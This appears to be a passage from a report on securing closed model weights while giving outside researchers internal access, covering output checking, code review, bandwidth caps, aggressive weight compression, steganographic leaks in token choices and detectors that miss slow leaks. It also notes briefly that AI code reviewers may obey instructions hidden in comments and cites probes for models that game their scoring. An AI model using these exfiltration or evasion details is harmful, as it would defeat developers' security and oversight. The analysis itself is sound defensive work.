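According to OpenSAFELY, researchers write their code on their own computers, using randomly generated dummy data with the same structure as the real records. Once an automatic check shows that the code runs without errors, the platform packs it into a container and sends it to the data centre that holds the records. The code runs there automatically, and no person has to approve each run. The platform logs every run in public, and researchers have to publish their code with their results.

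When a run finishes, the researcher can view the tables and graphs inside the secure environment with a tool called Airlock, which automatically restricts very large files and certain file types. To take anything out, the researcher must explain what each file shows. Two checkers, who have completed a course and passed an exam, then approve each file, reject it or ask for changes. OpenSAFELY's *Permitted Outputs Policy* allows only figures for groups of people, with small numbers removed, and prohibits outputs that are "excessive in size".

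OpenSAFELY used to release log files that contained results, but checkers found it hard to separate the results from long warning messages. OpenSAFELY's *Updated output checking processes* now recommends saving results separately in standard formats. A host that used NNsight for a closed model would face the same problem if, like NDIF, it sent back everything a visitor's code prints.

The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) has the most detailed workload figures. Researchers made 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022, and the monthly number rose from fewer than 10 to more than 40. The typical request contained five files. Checkers answered 49% of requests within two days and 91% within seven. Of the 75 reviews they timed, about 55% took less than 10 minutes and about 95% took less than 30.

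The core team had a dozen checkers, all of them researchers who used the platform themselves, according to the Bennett Institute's *The Opensafely Output Checking Service* (2023). Two years later, the institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) reported that most checks still took less than half an hour and most requests less than a week. NHS England now charges £25,000 per project to use the service, of which checking is only one part, according to the institute's *OpenSAFELY news you can apply to do non-COVID research from today* (2026).

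In the 2021–22 figures, the median project had made only two requests, although many projects weren't finished. Researchers can fix most bugs on the dummy data and look at intermediate results in Airlock, so they need the checkers only when they want to take results out.

A host could copy much of this. Visitors could debug their experiments on a small open model that uses the same commands as the closed one, which would catch crashes and tensors of the wrong shape. They would still need the closed model to learn anything about it, just as doctors can't discover a drug's side effects in randomly generated records. The host's version of Airlock would also have to display very little at a time, since visitors could copy weights from a screen.

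### Why a tensor is harder to check than a table

*Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, by Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues, gives the example of a table showing that one female accountant in Cornwall has died of a new Covid variant. Her neighbours might recognise her. A checker can find the problem by looking for small numbers, without needing to see the original records or know how the code works. The researcher can then solve it by combining Cornwall with other counties.

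Suppose instead that a visitor to a hosted model asks to take out a deception probe with 16,384 weights. The checker can confirm that the file has the right number of entries, but model weights disguised as a probe would pass that test, as they could in a file of activations. To rule this out, the checker would have to read the code that produced the probe or train the probe again.

Ritchie and colleagues describe a similar problem with machine-learning models trained on confidential records. A very large statistical model might have about a hundred coefficients, while a machine-learning model can have millions, usually in a file that people can't read. Some kinds of model contain copies of the records they were trained on, and a researcher may not realise this. Someone could also deliberately hide data in other kinds, and Ritchie and colleagues found no clear way for staff to check for it.

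OpenSAFELY mostly avoids the problem. Its *Permitted Methods Policy* excludes neural networks, random forests, clustering and language models, partly because their outputs are hard to check. Researchers need special permission to use these methods even if they don't plan to take the results out. Logistic regression, a common way to train simple probes, is permitted. A sparse autoencoder is a neural network, so it would not be allowed.

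OpenSAFELY's checkers also deal mainly with honest mistakes. Ritchie and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone has smuggled data out of such a research environment in their results, and for ordinary statistics they see almost no incentive to try. Bucknall and colleagues estimate that a leading model costs tens of millions of dollars to train, so the incentive to steal its weights is much stronger. OpenSAFELY's good record is therefore weak evidence that human checkers would stop thieves.

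Model weights are easier to protect than patient records in one respect, though, because a thief needs an enormous quantity of numbers to copy a model, while a single number can expose a patient. A table of 1,000 numbers takes up about 4 kilobytes, so it would take around 200 million such tables to carry the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B. A host could release small, readable tables after a quick look, as long as it automatically limited the total amount released. Its checkers would then have more time for probes and other large files, where they are most likely to be fooled.

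### What expert reviewers catch and miss

If checkers can't tell where a tensor came from, the host has to rely more on reading the code. Two attacks on widely used open-source software give some idea of how well experts do this.

In a study that became public in April 2021, University of Minnesota researchers used false accounts to send deliberately faulty changes to the developers of the Linux operating system. *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* quotes the Linux news site LWN, which reported that reviewers rejected three of the four changes meant to contain a bug, and that the fourth was harmless because the researchers had made a mistake. This account differs from the claim, sometimes made about the study, that it proves reviewers let malicious code in. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy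 patches* reports that the project's advisory board later found none of the faulty code in the main version of Linux.

Three changes are far too few to measure how good the reviewers were, and the reviewers sometimes rejected the code for reasons other than the planted bug. The reason matters to a host because a reviewer who rejects a program only for being badly written, without recognising an attempted theft, won't know to close the account, and the thief can tidy up the code and resubmit it.

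After the affair, a senior Linux developer prepared to remove 190 earlier changes from the university, and others spent more than a week checking them and found that most were fine. A host that caught a malicious visitor would similarly need to recheck everything that visitor had run.

Reviewers did much worse with xz, a compression tool used in most Linux systems. Somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for about two years, became one of the project's maintainers, and then, in early 2024, added a backdoor that could have given an attacker control of many servers. The malicious code was inside files that looked like test data for the compressor, and the instructions that activated it were only in the packaged release, not in the public source code that other developers would read. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it because logins on his machine took about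 half a second too long.

A host's reviewers could miss an attack in the same way if they read a visitor's Python but not the files that come with it. The host should build every program itself from the exact code its reviewers approved, and accept data files only in formats that can't run code. It also shouldn't relax its checks for visitors who have behaved well for years, because Jia Tan had a similar record.

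Even a reviewer who reads everything needs an unusual combination of skills. For example, they must recognize that a harmless-looking table of correlations can reveal a layer's weights. Security engineers may not know the mathematics, and interpretability researchers may not be used to looking for theft.

Language models could help with both, and they read code much faster than people. But the flaws that AI helped to find in Vertex AI and Artifactory were accidental. Code written to fool the reviewer is harder to catch, especially if the thief can practise privately on the same model until it approves the code. An AI reviewer may also follow instructions hidden in a comment. A host would be wise to let AI reviewers reject programs or flag suspicious lines, but leave approval to people.

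### What 1,500 reviews a week would take

Suppose a host has 300 visitors and each submits five revised experiments a week. That makes 1,500 reviews a week, or 6,500 a month, about 160 times as many as OpenSAFELY's checkers handled in late 2022. If each reviewer can spend 30 hours a week reading code, the host would need roughly this many:

| Time per reading | One reviewer per program | Two reviewers per program |
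|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes, close to OpenSAFELY's pace | 13 | 25 |
| 27 minutes, as in the 2024 trial | 23 | 45 |
| 1 hour | 50 | 100 |

The bottom row is probably the most realistic for programs that run beside the weights, because code takes longer to understand than a table. Few hosts could hire 100 people with the right skills. Shevlane suggested a central organisation that would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide on access. This would let developers share reviewers, but it wouldn't reduce the number of programs the reviewers have to read.

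Boredom would be a problem too. With 25 reviewers and two readings per program, each person would read 120 programs a week. If one program in 10,000 were malicious, a reviewer would see one about every 19 months. The host could keep reviewers alert, and find out how much they miss, by adding harmless imitations of attacks to the programs they read. The reviewers should agree to this in advance, which the Linux developers did not do.

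Waiting for approval would also slow visitors' work. A researcher might find that a probe works surprisingly well at one layer, check whether it is only responding to the wording of the prompts, rewrite the prompts, and then patch activations to see what the model does with the information. Each experiment depends on the last. Twenty such steps at ten minutes each take an afternoon, but they take 40 days with a two-day wait before each one and nearly five months with a one-week wait. If people also have to check the results before the researcher can see them, the wait could double.

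Visitors would adapt by submitting one long program that tries every layer and every set of prompts, which is harder to review and produces more output. They would also stop following up small oddities, which is how researchers often notice things nobody was looking for. Five revisions a week are possible only if the host answers within a day. A slower host would have fewer programs to review, but only because its visitors were doing less research.

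The host can avoid many reviews by approving a program once and letting the visitor change the prompts, layers and other settings within fixed limits. It can avoid even more by following OpenSAFELY and checking mainly the results that leave. If visitors' code runs on separate machines without weights, and visitors can look at limited results there, each visitor may need to take files away only about five times a year. Three hundred visitors would then make 1,500 requests a year instead of 1,500 a week. If two checkers each spend 15 minutes on a request, their combined work is about 14 hours a week. The host could save its slow, careful code review for the few experiments that have to run beside the weights.

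## Anthropic's bandwidth limits and the verification of outputs

Someone who checks a visitor's results has to judge what a file contains, but a bandwidth limit only counts bytes, so a thief can't get around it by encrypting the weights or disguising them as activations. Over a fast connection, a thief could copy out the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B's weights within minutes. If the host lets out only 30 gigabytes a day, the same theft takes at least 27 days, which gives the host that long to notice it.

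The bandwidth limit can apply to outgoing data alone, so prompts, datasets and software still come in at full speed. The device that enforces it can be much simpler than a sandbox, which leaves an attacker fewer flaws to find. Most secrets other than model weights are too small to protect this way. An attacker could copy out an email archive or a program's source code within minutes under any limit that allows normal work.

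### From a 2024 proposal to Anthropic's servers

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) works out the idea for companies that sell access to their models. It proposes capping the total data that can leave the servers, so that even an intruder who controlled them completely couldn't get the weights out. The cap has to leave room for customers' answers, so the scheme gives full protection only if all the answers together take up less space than the weights.

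Greenblatt imagined a future model with 100 terabytes of weights that writes a short book for every person on Earth. At 100,000 tokens per book, the total would be 800 trillion tokens. If the company could compress each token to 0.1 bits, the books would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights. To do this, the servers would use a weaker model to predict the text and send only corrections to the predictions. A copy of the weaker model outside the servers would use the corrections to reconstruct the text. Fabien Roger got below 1 bit per token in tests with small models, but 0.1 bits looked unlikely without further measures. At 1 bit per token, the books would be as large as the weights.

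Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that such a scheme could cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and about a 60% chance that compressing answers and restricting uploads would at least be a useful line of defence. He later became less optimistic because companies had begun to favour smaller models, whose weights take less time to transfer out.

More recent estimates are also less favourable. *Text compression can help secure model weights* (Rinberg, 2026) estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is about the same size. A limit just high enough to serve customers would therefore delay a theft by only a day. Rinberg and his co-authors compressed chat text to about 9% of its original size with a language model adapted to each subject, which would allow a limit eleven times lower. A reader of the post pointed out that a thief who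 used the whole connection would be caught, because every customer's request would fail. The thief could therefore use only the spare capacity that the company keeps for busy periods.

Anthropic introduced "preliminary" bandwidth limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the limits as experimental, whereas many of the other new controls followed established practice. Anthropic had to learn how data was leaving its systems before it could restrict the flow, and this also helped it detect attacks. It expected the limits to become low enough over time that a thief could hardly finish copying the weights before setting off an alarm. Eventually, it might have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

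Anthropic was still using the limits in August 2026. It listed them among ten controls that protect its weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them without saying which six, so outsiders can't tell how low the limits now are or what exceptions they have.

ASL-3 does not cover what Anthropic calls sophisticated insiders, people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. A visitor whose code runs beside the weights would have much the same access. A bandwidth limit might still slow the visitor down, but a host can't assume protections like Anthropic's would be enough.

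### NDIF's claim of months or years

In a footnote to his 2024 memo, Bau suggested that NDIF's approach would make bandwidth limits unusually effective. Researchers could run their calculations on the host's machines and download very little, so the host could set a low limit. Stealing a very large closed model would then take "many months or years", even with the bandwidth of all users combined.

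Whether this is true depends on how much each visitor may export. If 300 visitors may each export 100 megabytes a day, together they can move 30 gigabytes a day, or 810 gigabytes in 27 days. A daily limit of 100 megabytes is modest for this kind of research, since a single 2,000-token prompt produces 66 megabytes of activations at one layer of Llama 3.1 405B.

The claim looks more plausible if the thief has only one account, since one visitor taking 100 megabytes a day would need about 22 years. But all these figures assume that the thief takes the weights at full size.

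### Shrinking the weights before stealing them

Companies compress models to run them more cheaply, usually by no more than a factor of four, because the compressed model still has to run quickly and well. A thief can compress much further and repair some of the damage afterwards. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) replaced small groups of weights with entries from a shared list of typical groups. They then rebuilt the model and trained it further to recover some of the lost quality.

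They tested two small open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. The last column applies each level of compression to a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, at 30 gigabytes a day:

| Model tested | Bits per weight | MMLU score | Days to move a 405B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 56.5 | 27 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 55.5 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 54.9 | 1.9 |
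| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 48.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 70.5 | 27 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 65.5 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 61.2 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 48.5 | 2.5 |

Brown and colleagues describe the result at 1.15 bits as sixteenfold compression, although dividing 16 by 1.15 gives about 14. The smaller model lost 1.6 points, while the larger one lost 22 points under milder compression. The larger model received only 50 million tokens of repair training instead of a billion, so the comparison doesn't show whether larger models are harder to compress. Even a billion tokens is only about 0.01% of what the smaller model originally trained on, and a thief could probably use much more.

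The paper suggests that large models may compress better than small ones. Llama 3 70B's weights stayed close to their original values even at 0.1 bits per weight, a 160-fold reduction, but Brown and colleagues didn't test how well the compressed model worked. A 405B model compressed to the same degree would take up about 5 gigabytes, and if it still worked, an attacker could steal a usable copy in four hours.

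Shrinking the weights sixteenfold, to about 51 gigabytes, is already enough to undermine NDIF's claim at 100 megabytes per visitor a day. At that rate, 300 accounts could export the weights in 1.7 days, and a single account could do it in about 17 months. For the theft to take 300 accounts a full year, the host would have to lower the allowance to about 460 kilobytes per visitor a day, which is enough for 14 simple probes or the activations of 14 tokens at one layer. Bau's claim can therefore hold for visitors who train their probes on the host's machines, but not for those who download activations.

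The extra time matters because the host has a chance of noticing the theft each day. Brown and colleagues calculate the thief's chance of success as

$$(1-p)^T$$

where $p$ is the chance of detection on any one day and $T$ is the number of days the theft takes. If $p$ is 1%, which is only an illustration, a 27-day theft succeeds 76% of the time and a 1.7-day theft 98% of the time. A thief who needs 17 months with one account succeeds less than 1% of the time.

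### Harder to compress, harder to assemble, easier to trace

Brown and colleagues also tested three ways of protecting the weights themselves. They first trained a model to make its weights less alike and therefore harder to compress. Compression became only 3–10% harder, which would add a few hours to a two-day theft.

Their second defence regularly changes the weights without changing what the model does. For example, the host can transform the matrices that compute attention queries and keys so that the changes cancel out in the attention scores. Pieces stolen on different days then don't fit together. Brown and colleagues found that a thief could still convert the pieces to a common form and get a single layer working again with little training, but repairing a whole model this way was much harder. The defence would also hinder some honest research, because a probe trained on the model's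 query vectors could fail after the weights change.

They were most optimistic about forensic watermarks, small changes to the weights that record when and where a copy was in use. Adding one to a layer took a tenth of a second, and the watermark survived brief further training. They didn't test whether a thief could remove it deliberately. A watermark could help a host prove that a model was stolen and trace it to a particular server and date. But it can't identify the thief if 300 visitors share that server, and it doesn't help recover the weights.

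### Recomputing what the model should have written

A thief who has to stay under a bandwidth limit may try to hide weights in data that the host expects to send, such as the model's answers. A thief who controls the server can do this by choosing between equally plausible words according to a secret code. The answers still read normally, so a filter that looks for strange text will probably miss the hidden data.

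Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose checking the choices themselves. A language model usually picks each token at random from the likely ones, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. A second machine with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore pick almost exactly the same tokens. The check has four steps:

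1. The system records each prompt, answer and seed in a log that an intruder can't alter.
2. A separate, trusted machine secretly selects a random sample of the answers.
3. It runs the model on each prompt and answer, and calculates how likely the server was to choose each token with that seed.
4. It flags improbable tokens, and the security team investigates if there are too many.

The check is typically three to ten times as fast as writing the answer, because the model has to write one token at a time but can process a finished text all at once.

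Rounding makes the check imperfect. GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order, and when two tokens are almost tied, the tiny difference in the result can change which one wins. A thief can hide data in these near-ties. If $A_t$ is the set of tokens that the checker would accept at position $t$, an answer can carry at most

$$\sum_t \log_2 |A_t| \text{ bits}$$

An answer can carry hidden data only at positions where more than one token is acceptable, and a position with two acceptable tokens can carry one bit. Rinberg and colleagues found that about 2% of positions had more than one acceptable token. If each of those has two, a 500-token answer can carry about 10 hidden bits.

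Tests of the method used 500 prompts from real conversations on four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 30 billion weights. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method reduced the amount of data a thief could smuggle out in answers to less than 0.5% of what would be possible without checks. A theft that would otherwise take one day would take over 200 days. The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 1%, while its introduction gives 0.01%. Because the method judges individual tokens, an honest 500-token answer would contain about five false alarms at a rate of 1%, while at 0.01% only about one answer in 20 would contain any.

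Even the lower rate would soon produce too many alarms for a security team to investigate one by one. Rinberg and colleagues leave the host to decide how to combine the evidence, whether by user, request or machine.

### A running score for suspicion, and the leaks it misses

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, developed a way to combine weak evidence from many answers. Their test first measures how often honest answers contain a suspicious mismatch, meaning a token that differs from the expected one even though the choice wasn't very close. It then keeps a running score, which starts at 1 and changes after every answer:

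$$M_J = \prod_{j=1}^{J} \bigl(1 + \lambda_j (A_j - q)\bigr)$$

Here $A_j$ is 1 if answer $j$ contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, $q$ is a cautious estimate of the honest rate, and $\lambda_j$ sets how strongly the test reacts. For example, if $q$ is 10% and $\lambda_j$ is at its maximum of 5, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5 and any other answer halves it. On honest traffic the two effects balance out on average, so the score rarely gets high. The test averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of "close", and raises the alarm when the average reaches 200. If honest traffic doesn't change, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, no matter how long the test runs.

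The test caught every simulated theft by an intruder who couldn't see the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tried Rinberg and colleagues' method with an alarm at the first dangerous token. That version missed all of these thefts and raised false alarms in nearly every honest run. Rinberg and colleagues hadn't recommended such a simple rule, so the result mainly shows how much detection depends on combining the evidence well.

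An intruder who knows the seed can hide data only in the closest ties. The test was much less reliable against this attack, especially when it leaked data slowly. The table gives the share of simulated thefts that it caught within 250 answers, with the leak rate in bits per token in brackets:

| Model | Slow leak | Medium leak | Fast leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% (0.007) | 46% (0.018) | 100% (0.036) |
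| Qwen3-32B | 6% (0.010) | 100% (0.026) | 100% (0.047) |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% (0.010) | 0% (0.024) | 2% (0.046) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% (0.007) | 0% (0.017) | 0% (0.030) |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models, which route each token to a few experts. They produced more mismatches in honest runs, which made the thief harder to detect. Four models are too few to show that this design causes the problem, but the result is a concern for hosts because very large models such as GLM-5 also use it.

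The missed leaks are still far too slow to steal a large model. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking even the compressed weights of Llama 3.1 405B would require about 13 trillion tokens. If a host's visitors together generated a billion tokens a day, that would take about 36 years.

### Re-running a visitor's experiment

Both papers deal with ordinary text from a model running on the company's own software. In hosted research, the output may be a table or a probe, and the visitor may have written the program that produces it. To verify such a result, the host would have to rerun the program in a trusted copy of the system, with the same inputs and seed, and compare the outputs.

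A match proves that the result came from the program, but not that the program is harmless. If the visitor's code copies weights into its results, the second run will copy the same weights and the outputs will agree. Rinberg and colleagues likewise exclude cases in which a model reveals its own weights as intended behaviour. The check also depends on the trusted machine running only trusted code. If a host re-ran visitors' programs on that machine, it would expose a second copy of the weights to them, and a malicious program could also attack the checker.

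Re-running still helps against an intruder who has taken over the server and adds stolen data to honest visitors' results, because the additions would be missing from the second run. For this to work, the host would need to keep the second run in a separate sandbox and start from a clean copy of the software each time.

The method works best with a fixed query interface, because the host then re-runs only its own code. The host doesn't have to repeat every job, either. If it secretly re-runs 5% of jobs and a thief tampers with 100, the chance that it checks at least one of them is

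$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%$$

Training is harder to verify than a single run of the model. Small rounding differences can grow over thousands of steps, so two training runs of the same code may produce noticeably different autoencoders even if nobody has tampered with them. The host could require software that always adds numbers in the same order, but this would slow training.

Visitors' unusual experiments also make normal behaviour hard to define. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that their guarantee may fail if the prompts or the serving software change, or if someone chooses prompts in response to earlier results, as researchers routinely do. A host might have to calibrate the test separately for each type of experiment, and even then, a visitor who steers the model in a new way could cause false alarms.

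### Whose allowance should the host limit?

A cap per visitor protects well against one stolen account but poorly against many. Brown and colleagues consider a thief who spreads the theft over as many as 200,000 fake accounts on a public service. A research host can vet its visitors and would easily spot that many fake accounts, but one poisoned software package could compromise dozens of real ones.

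A pooled cap limits what all visitors can export together, so extra accounts don't help the thief. However, one busy laboratory could use up everybody's allowance for the day. Combining the two types of cap avoids this and protects against both kinds of theft. For weights compressed sixteenfold to 51 gigabytes, a theft would take at least this long:

| Limit | One account | All 300 accounts |
|---|---|---|
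| 100 MB a day per visitor | 17 months | Under 2 days |
| 3 GB a day for everyone together | 17 days | 17 days |
| Both of these | 17 months | 17 days |
| 5 GB over the model's lifetime | Never complete | Never complete |

Only the lifetime cap stops a patient thief, because daily allowances keep renewing. A 5-gigabyte cap is low enough only if nobody can compress the weights much further. Brown and colleagues think 160-fold compression may be possible, and at that level the whole model would just about fit within the cap. The host also has to carry the count over when it releases a slightly retrained version, since most of the weights will have changed very little and a thief could combine pieces of both versions.

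If 300 visitors share 5 gigabytes equally, each can export about 17 megabytes over the whole time the host offers the model. That would be plenty for someone who exports finished probes, at 33 kilobytes each, but the activations from a single prompt could use it up. The host could keep part of the 5 gigabytes in reserve, let visitors apply for more, and have people check the largest requests.

All of these caps need to be enforced outside the visitor's sandbox and to cover logs, error messages and anything shown on a screen. The host should also track the total output from each server, because an intruder who controls one could hide data in the results of every visitor who uses it.

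### Smaller answers and coarser numbers

Fixed output formats can make it much easier for researchers to work under a low bandwidth cap. Suppose a visitor tests a probe on 1,000 prompts and receives one score per prompt, rounded to 16 levels. Each score takes four bits, so the whole result takes 500 bytes. If 300 visitors each ran 50 such tests a day, they would export a total of 7.5 megabytes a day. A thief who could replace every bit of every result with stolen data would need 18 years to export the compressed weights. Under these conditions, NDIF's claim holds with a wide margin, and researchers can still do a lot of work.

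Rounding alone does little to protect large exports, but it becomes much stronger if the host also re-runs its own export program to check the numbers. Two runs that haven't been tampered with will almost always round to the same value. If their results differ by at most 1% of the gap between permitted values, only about 2% of the numbers would be close enough to a boundary to round either way, and each of these could hide at most one bit.

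A 500-million-token export from one layer of Llama 3.1 405B takes up 8.2 terabytes when rounded to 8 bits. With the check, a thief could hide only about 20 gigabytes in it. That is still two-fifths of the compressed weights, so the host would also need a size limit.

### Secrets that fit into any result

None of these limits protects small secrets. A 256-bit encryption key takes up only 32 bytes, and a host that blocked outputs of that size would have to block nearly every result. The sequential test missed a leak of 0.03 bits per token, and at that rate a visitor could export the key in about 17 answers of 500 tokens each. Passwords and another visitor's unpublished findings are nearly as easy to hide. Adapters are larger, typically 10 to 200 megabytes according to Rinberg, but a visitor with an allowance of 100 megabytes a day could still export one in two days or less.

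The host therefore has to keep small secrets out of the thief's reach. It can store keys and passwords on machines that never run visitors' code, and load a visitor's adapter and data only while that visitor's experiment is running.

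## What each arrangement leaves possible in research on model internals

All of these safeguards hinder researchers, and how much depends on the kind of work they do. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, made an early attempt to find out what access researchers need. They sorted 66 AI safety papers by the access each had used and interviewed 12 researchers.

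None of the 25 papers on interpretability relied only on a provider's interface. In 14 of them the researchers studied their own organisation's models, in nine they used open models, and in two they combined several kinds of access. Five of the 15 papers that tested models' behaviour used only an interface. The search began with papers from five companies and research groups and then added papers that cited those, so it probably overrepresents insiders. The lack of interpretability papers that used only an interface is easier to trust, because commercial interfaces at the time didn't show activations.

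Seven interviewees, all academics, said that access often decided whether a project went ahead. One recalled that their laboratory had "just settled on other projects". Eight interviewees complained about missing information. In one published case, a researcher attributed a model's behaviour to a training method that others later reported had never been used on it.

Even so, Bucknall and Trager left activations out of the core features they recommended for a research interface. They gave priority to token scores, fine-tuning, stable versions, families of related models and better documentation, and expected internals to matter more once interpretability methods had matured. They also noted, usefully for a cautious host, that a researcher can train a probe on activations without seeing them and can switch off part of a model without knowing the numbers there.

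In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue more strongly for deeper access, because auditors who can only send prompts and read answers may miss dangerous abilities that the model doesn't show in ordinary use. The group, which included Bau and Bucknall, likewise thought that an interface backed by legal and physical safeguards could provide much of this access without handing over the weights.

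Later work also considers how much time evaluators get and what they can see of the company beyond its models. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, which is too short for most research on internals, whatever access they have. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to see training records and interview staff as well as study internals. They describe four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible. They suggest that a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on site, under a strict confidentiality agreement.

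### Eight methods under four arrangements

The table treats each arrangement separately. "Fixed interface" means a short list of operations, like those of Tinker and vLLM-Lens, plus training programs that the host supplies. "Sandbox" means the two-room layout, in which visitors' code runs on machines without weights. Under "code review", visitors' code runs beside the weights after people approve it, and "slow" means that visitors must wait for approval of every new version. Under "output limits", the calculations stay on the host's machines, and each visitor can take out about 17 megabytes over the model's lifetime, which is an equal share of 5 gigabytes among 300 people.

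| Method | Fixed interface | Sandbox | Code review | Output limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Possible | Possible | Possible; slow | Possible |
| Steering | Possible | Possible; delays if code decides mid-run | Possible; slow | Possible |
| Activation patching | Possible; whole residual stream only | Possible; delays if code decides mid-run | Possible; slow | Possible |
| Sparse autoencoders | Possible; standard designs only | Possible; they stay inside | Possible; slow, and the file is hard to check | Possible; they stay inside |
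| Circuit tracing | Impossible | Possible; delays and fewer gradients | Possible; slow | Possible; only the graph leaves |
| Gradient attribution | Possible; input tokens only | Possible; some delay | Possible; slow | Possible; summary scores only |
| Direct study of weights | Impossible | Impossible | Possible; slow, summaries only | Possible; summaries only |
| Fine-tuning | Possible; adapters only | Possible; adapters only | Possible; slow | Possible; the new weights stay inside |

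Probing works well under every arrangement because it needs only activations, labels and a simple classifier. It is also currently one of the more useful methods. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal in models that are gaming their scoring instead of doing the task, and describes probes that detect it in real time.

Steering is nearly as easy, since researchers can send the vector with the prompt. A fixed interface for patching lets them replace the whole residual stream at a chosen layer and token. They can learn that the stream at layer 40 contains the answer, but not which attention head added it.

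For gradient attribution, the host can return how much each input token mattered. Gradients at points deeper inside the model give more detail but can also reveal weights. Under a tight output limit, the visitor would reduce each token's gradient to a single score before exporting it, which is how most people already plot it.

Researchers use circuit tracing to try to map the steps a model takes from a prompt to an answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described one version in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They first trained transcoders, which imitate the model's feed-forward blocks using interpretable features and are closely related to sparse autoencoders. They then calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and kept the strongest links as a graph.

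A short list of operations on the residual stream can't do this. In the second room, visitors could train transcoders if the host sent them each block's inputs and outputs. But working out the links can take thousands of gradient calculations inside the model, which a sensible host would restrict. The transcoders would also have to stay with the host, because a full set imitates a large part of the model and anyone who took it would have a rough copy.

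Studying the weights directly requires running code beside them, and the results can themselves reveal the weights. For example, a researcher might look for neurons in a layer of Llama 3.1 405B that write similar vectors to the residual stream. The layer has 53,248 neurons, so there are about 1.4 billion pairs to compare. A list of the 100 most similar pairs is harmless, but a complete table of dot products would reveal the whole matrix up to a rotation, so the host depends on the output limit for protection. Reading the weights openly would otherwise be the simplest warning sign for reviewers, but honest programs for this kind of research do it too.

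Two columns of the table limit fine-tuning to adapters because retraining all of a 405B model's weights would leave the host with a separate 810-gigabyte model to store, run and protect for each visitor. Another limit, not shown in the table, is that researchers can't find out how the original training shaped the model unless the host also opens up its training data and earlier versions of the model. They can still study what new training does.

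### A probe and an autoencoder under each arrangement

Take a model with a residual stream 10,000 numbers wide. A visitor wants to train a probe for deception on a million activations, which at two bytes per number come to

$$10^6 \times 10^4 \times 2 = 20 \text{ gigabytes}$$

The finished probe has 10,000 weights and takes up 20 kilobytes, a millionth of the data.

With a fixed interface, the visitor would do better to send the host a million labelled examples and let the host's program train the probe. The visitor gives up very little this way, since there are only a few common ways to train a linear probe. Downloading the 20 gigabytes instead would take 200 days at an allowance of 100 megabytes a day.

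In the sandbox, the activations arrive over a 100-gigabit connection in less than two seconds. The visitor can try a different loss, remove badly labelled examples and train again within the hour. Under code review, fixing a mistake in the labels could require another two-day wait.

An output limit hardly affects this project, because the visitor's 17 megabytes can hold more than 800 probes. A thief would need about 2.5 million files the size of one probe to carry out a 405B model, even after shrinking its weights sixteenfold to 51 gigabytes.

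Now suppose the visitor wants a sparse autoencoder with 160,000 features for the same model. It has one matrix to turn activations into features and another to turn them back:

$$2 \times 160{,}000 \times 10{,}000 \times 2 = 6.4 \text{ gigabytes}$$

Training it on 500 million tokens takes 10 terabytes of activations. The finished file is about an eighth the size of the compressed 405B model. If 160-fold compression worked, the whole stolen model would fit inside it.

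A host with a fixed interface would therefore train the autoencoder itself and keep it. The visitor could then send in text and receive the features that respond to each token. If 100 features are active and each takes six bytes, the visitor receives 600 bytes per token instead of 20,000, so this is also a way to look at activations while transferring less data. But the visitor couldn't test new designs, which are the subject of a lot of autoencoder research.

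The sandbox allows any design, and the data take about 13 minutes to cross between the rooms. Code review also allows any design, but reviewers can't check the finished file by looking at it. Output limits allow all 300 visitors together to take out at most 5 gigabytes, and the autoencoder is larger than that.

The visitor can still take some results home. A single feature's direction in the residual stream is a list of 10,000 numbers, the same size as a probe. Someone who has found 50 interesting features can take their directions home in a megabyte and write a paper about them. But nobody outside can search the other 159,950 features for something the first researcher overlooked.

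Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind released in 2024, helps illustrate that loss. It contains more than 400 sparse autoencoders for the open Gemma 2 models, and anyone can download the autoencoders. Its developers, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, reported saving about 20 pebibytes (22,500 terabytes) of activations. That is nearly 300,000 times the size of the Gemma 2 weights. Moving the activations would take three weeks over a 100-gigabit connection inside a building and about 20,000 years under a pooled export limit of 3 gigabytes a day.

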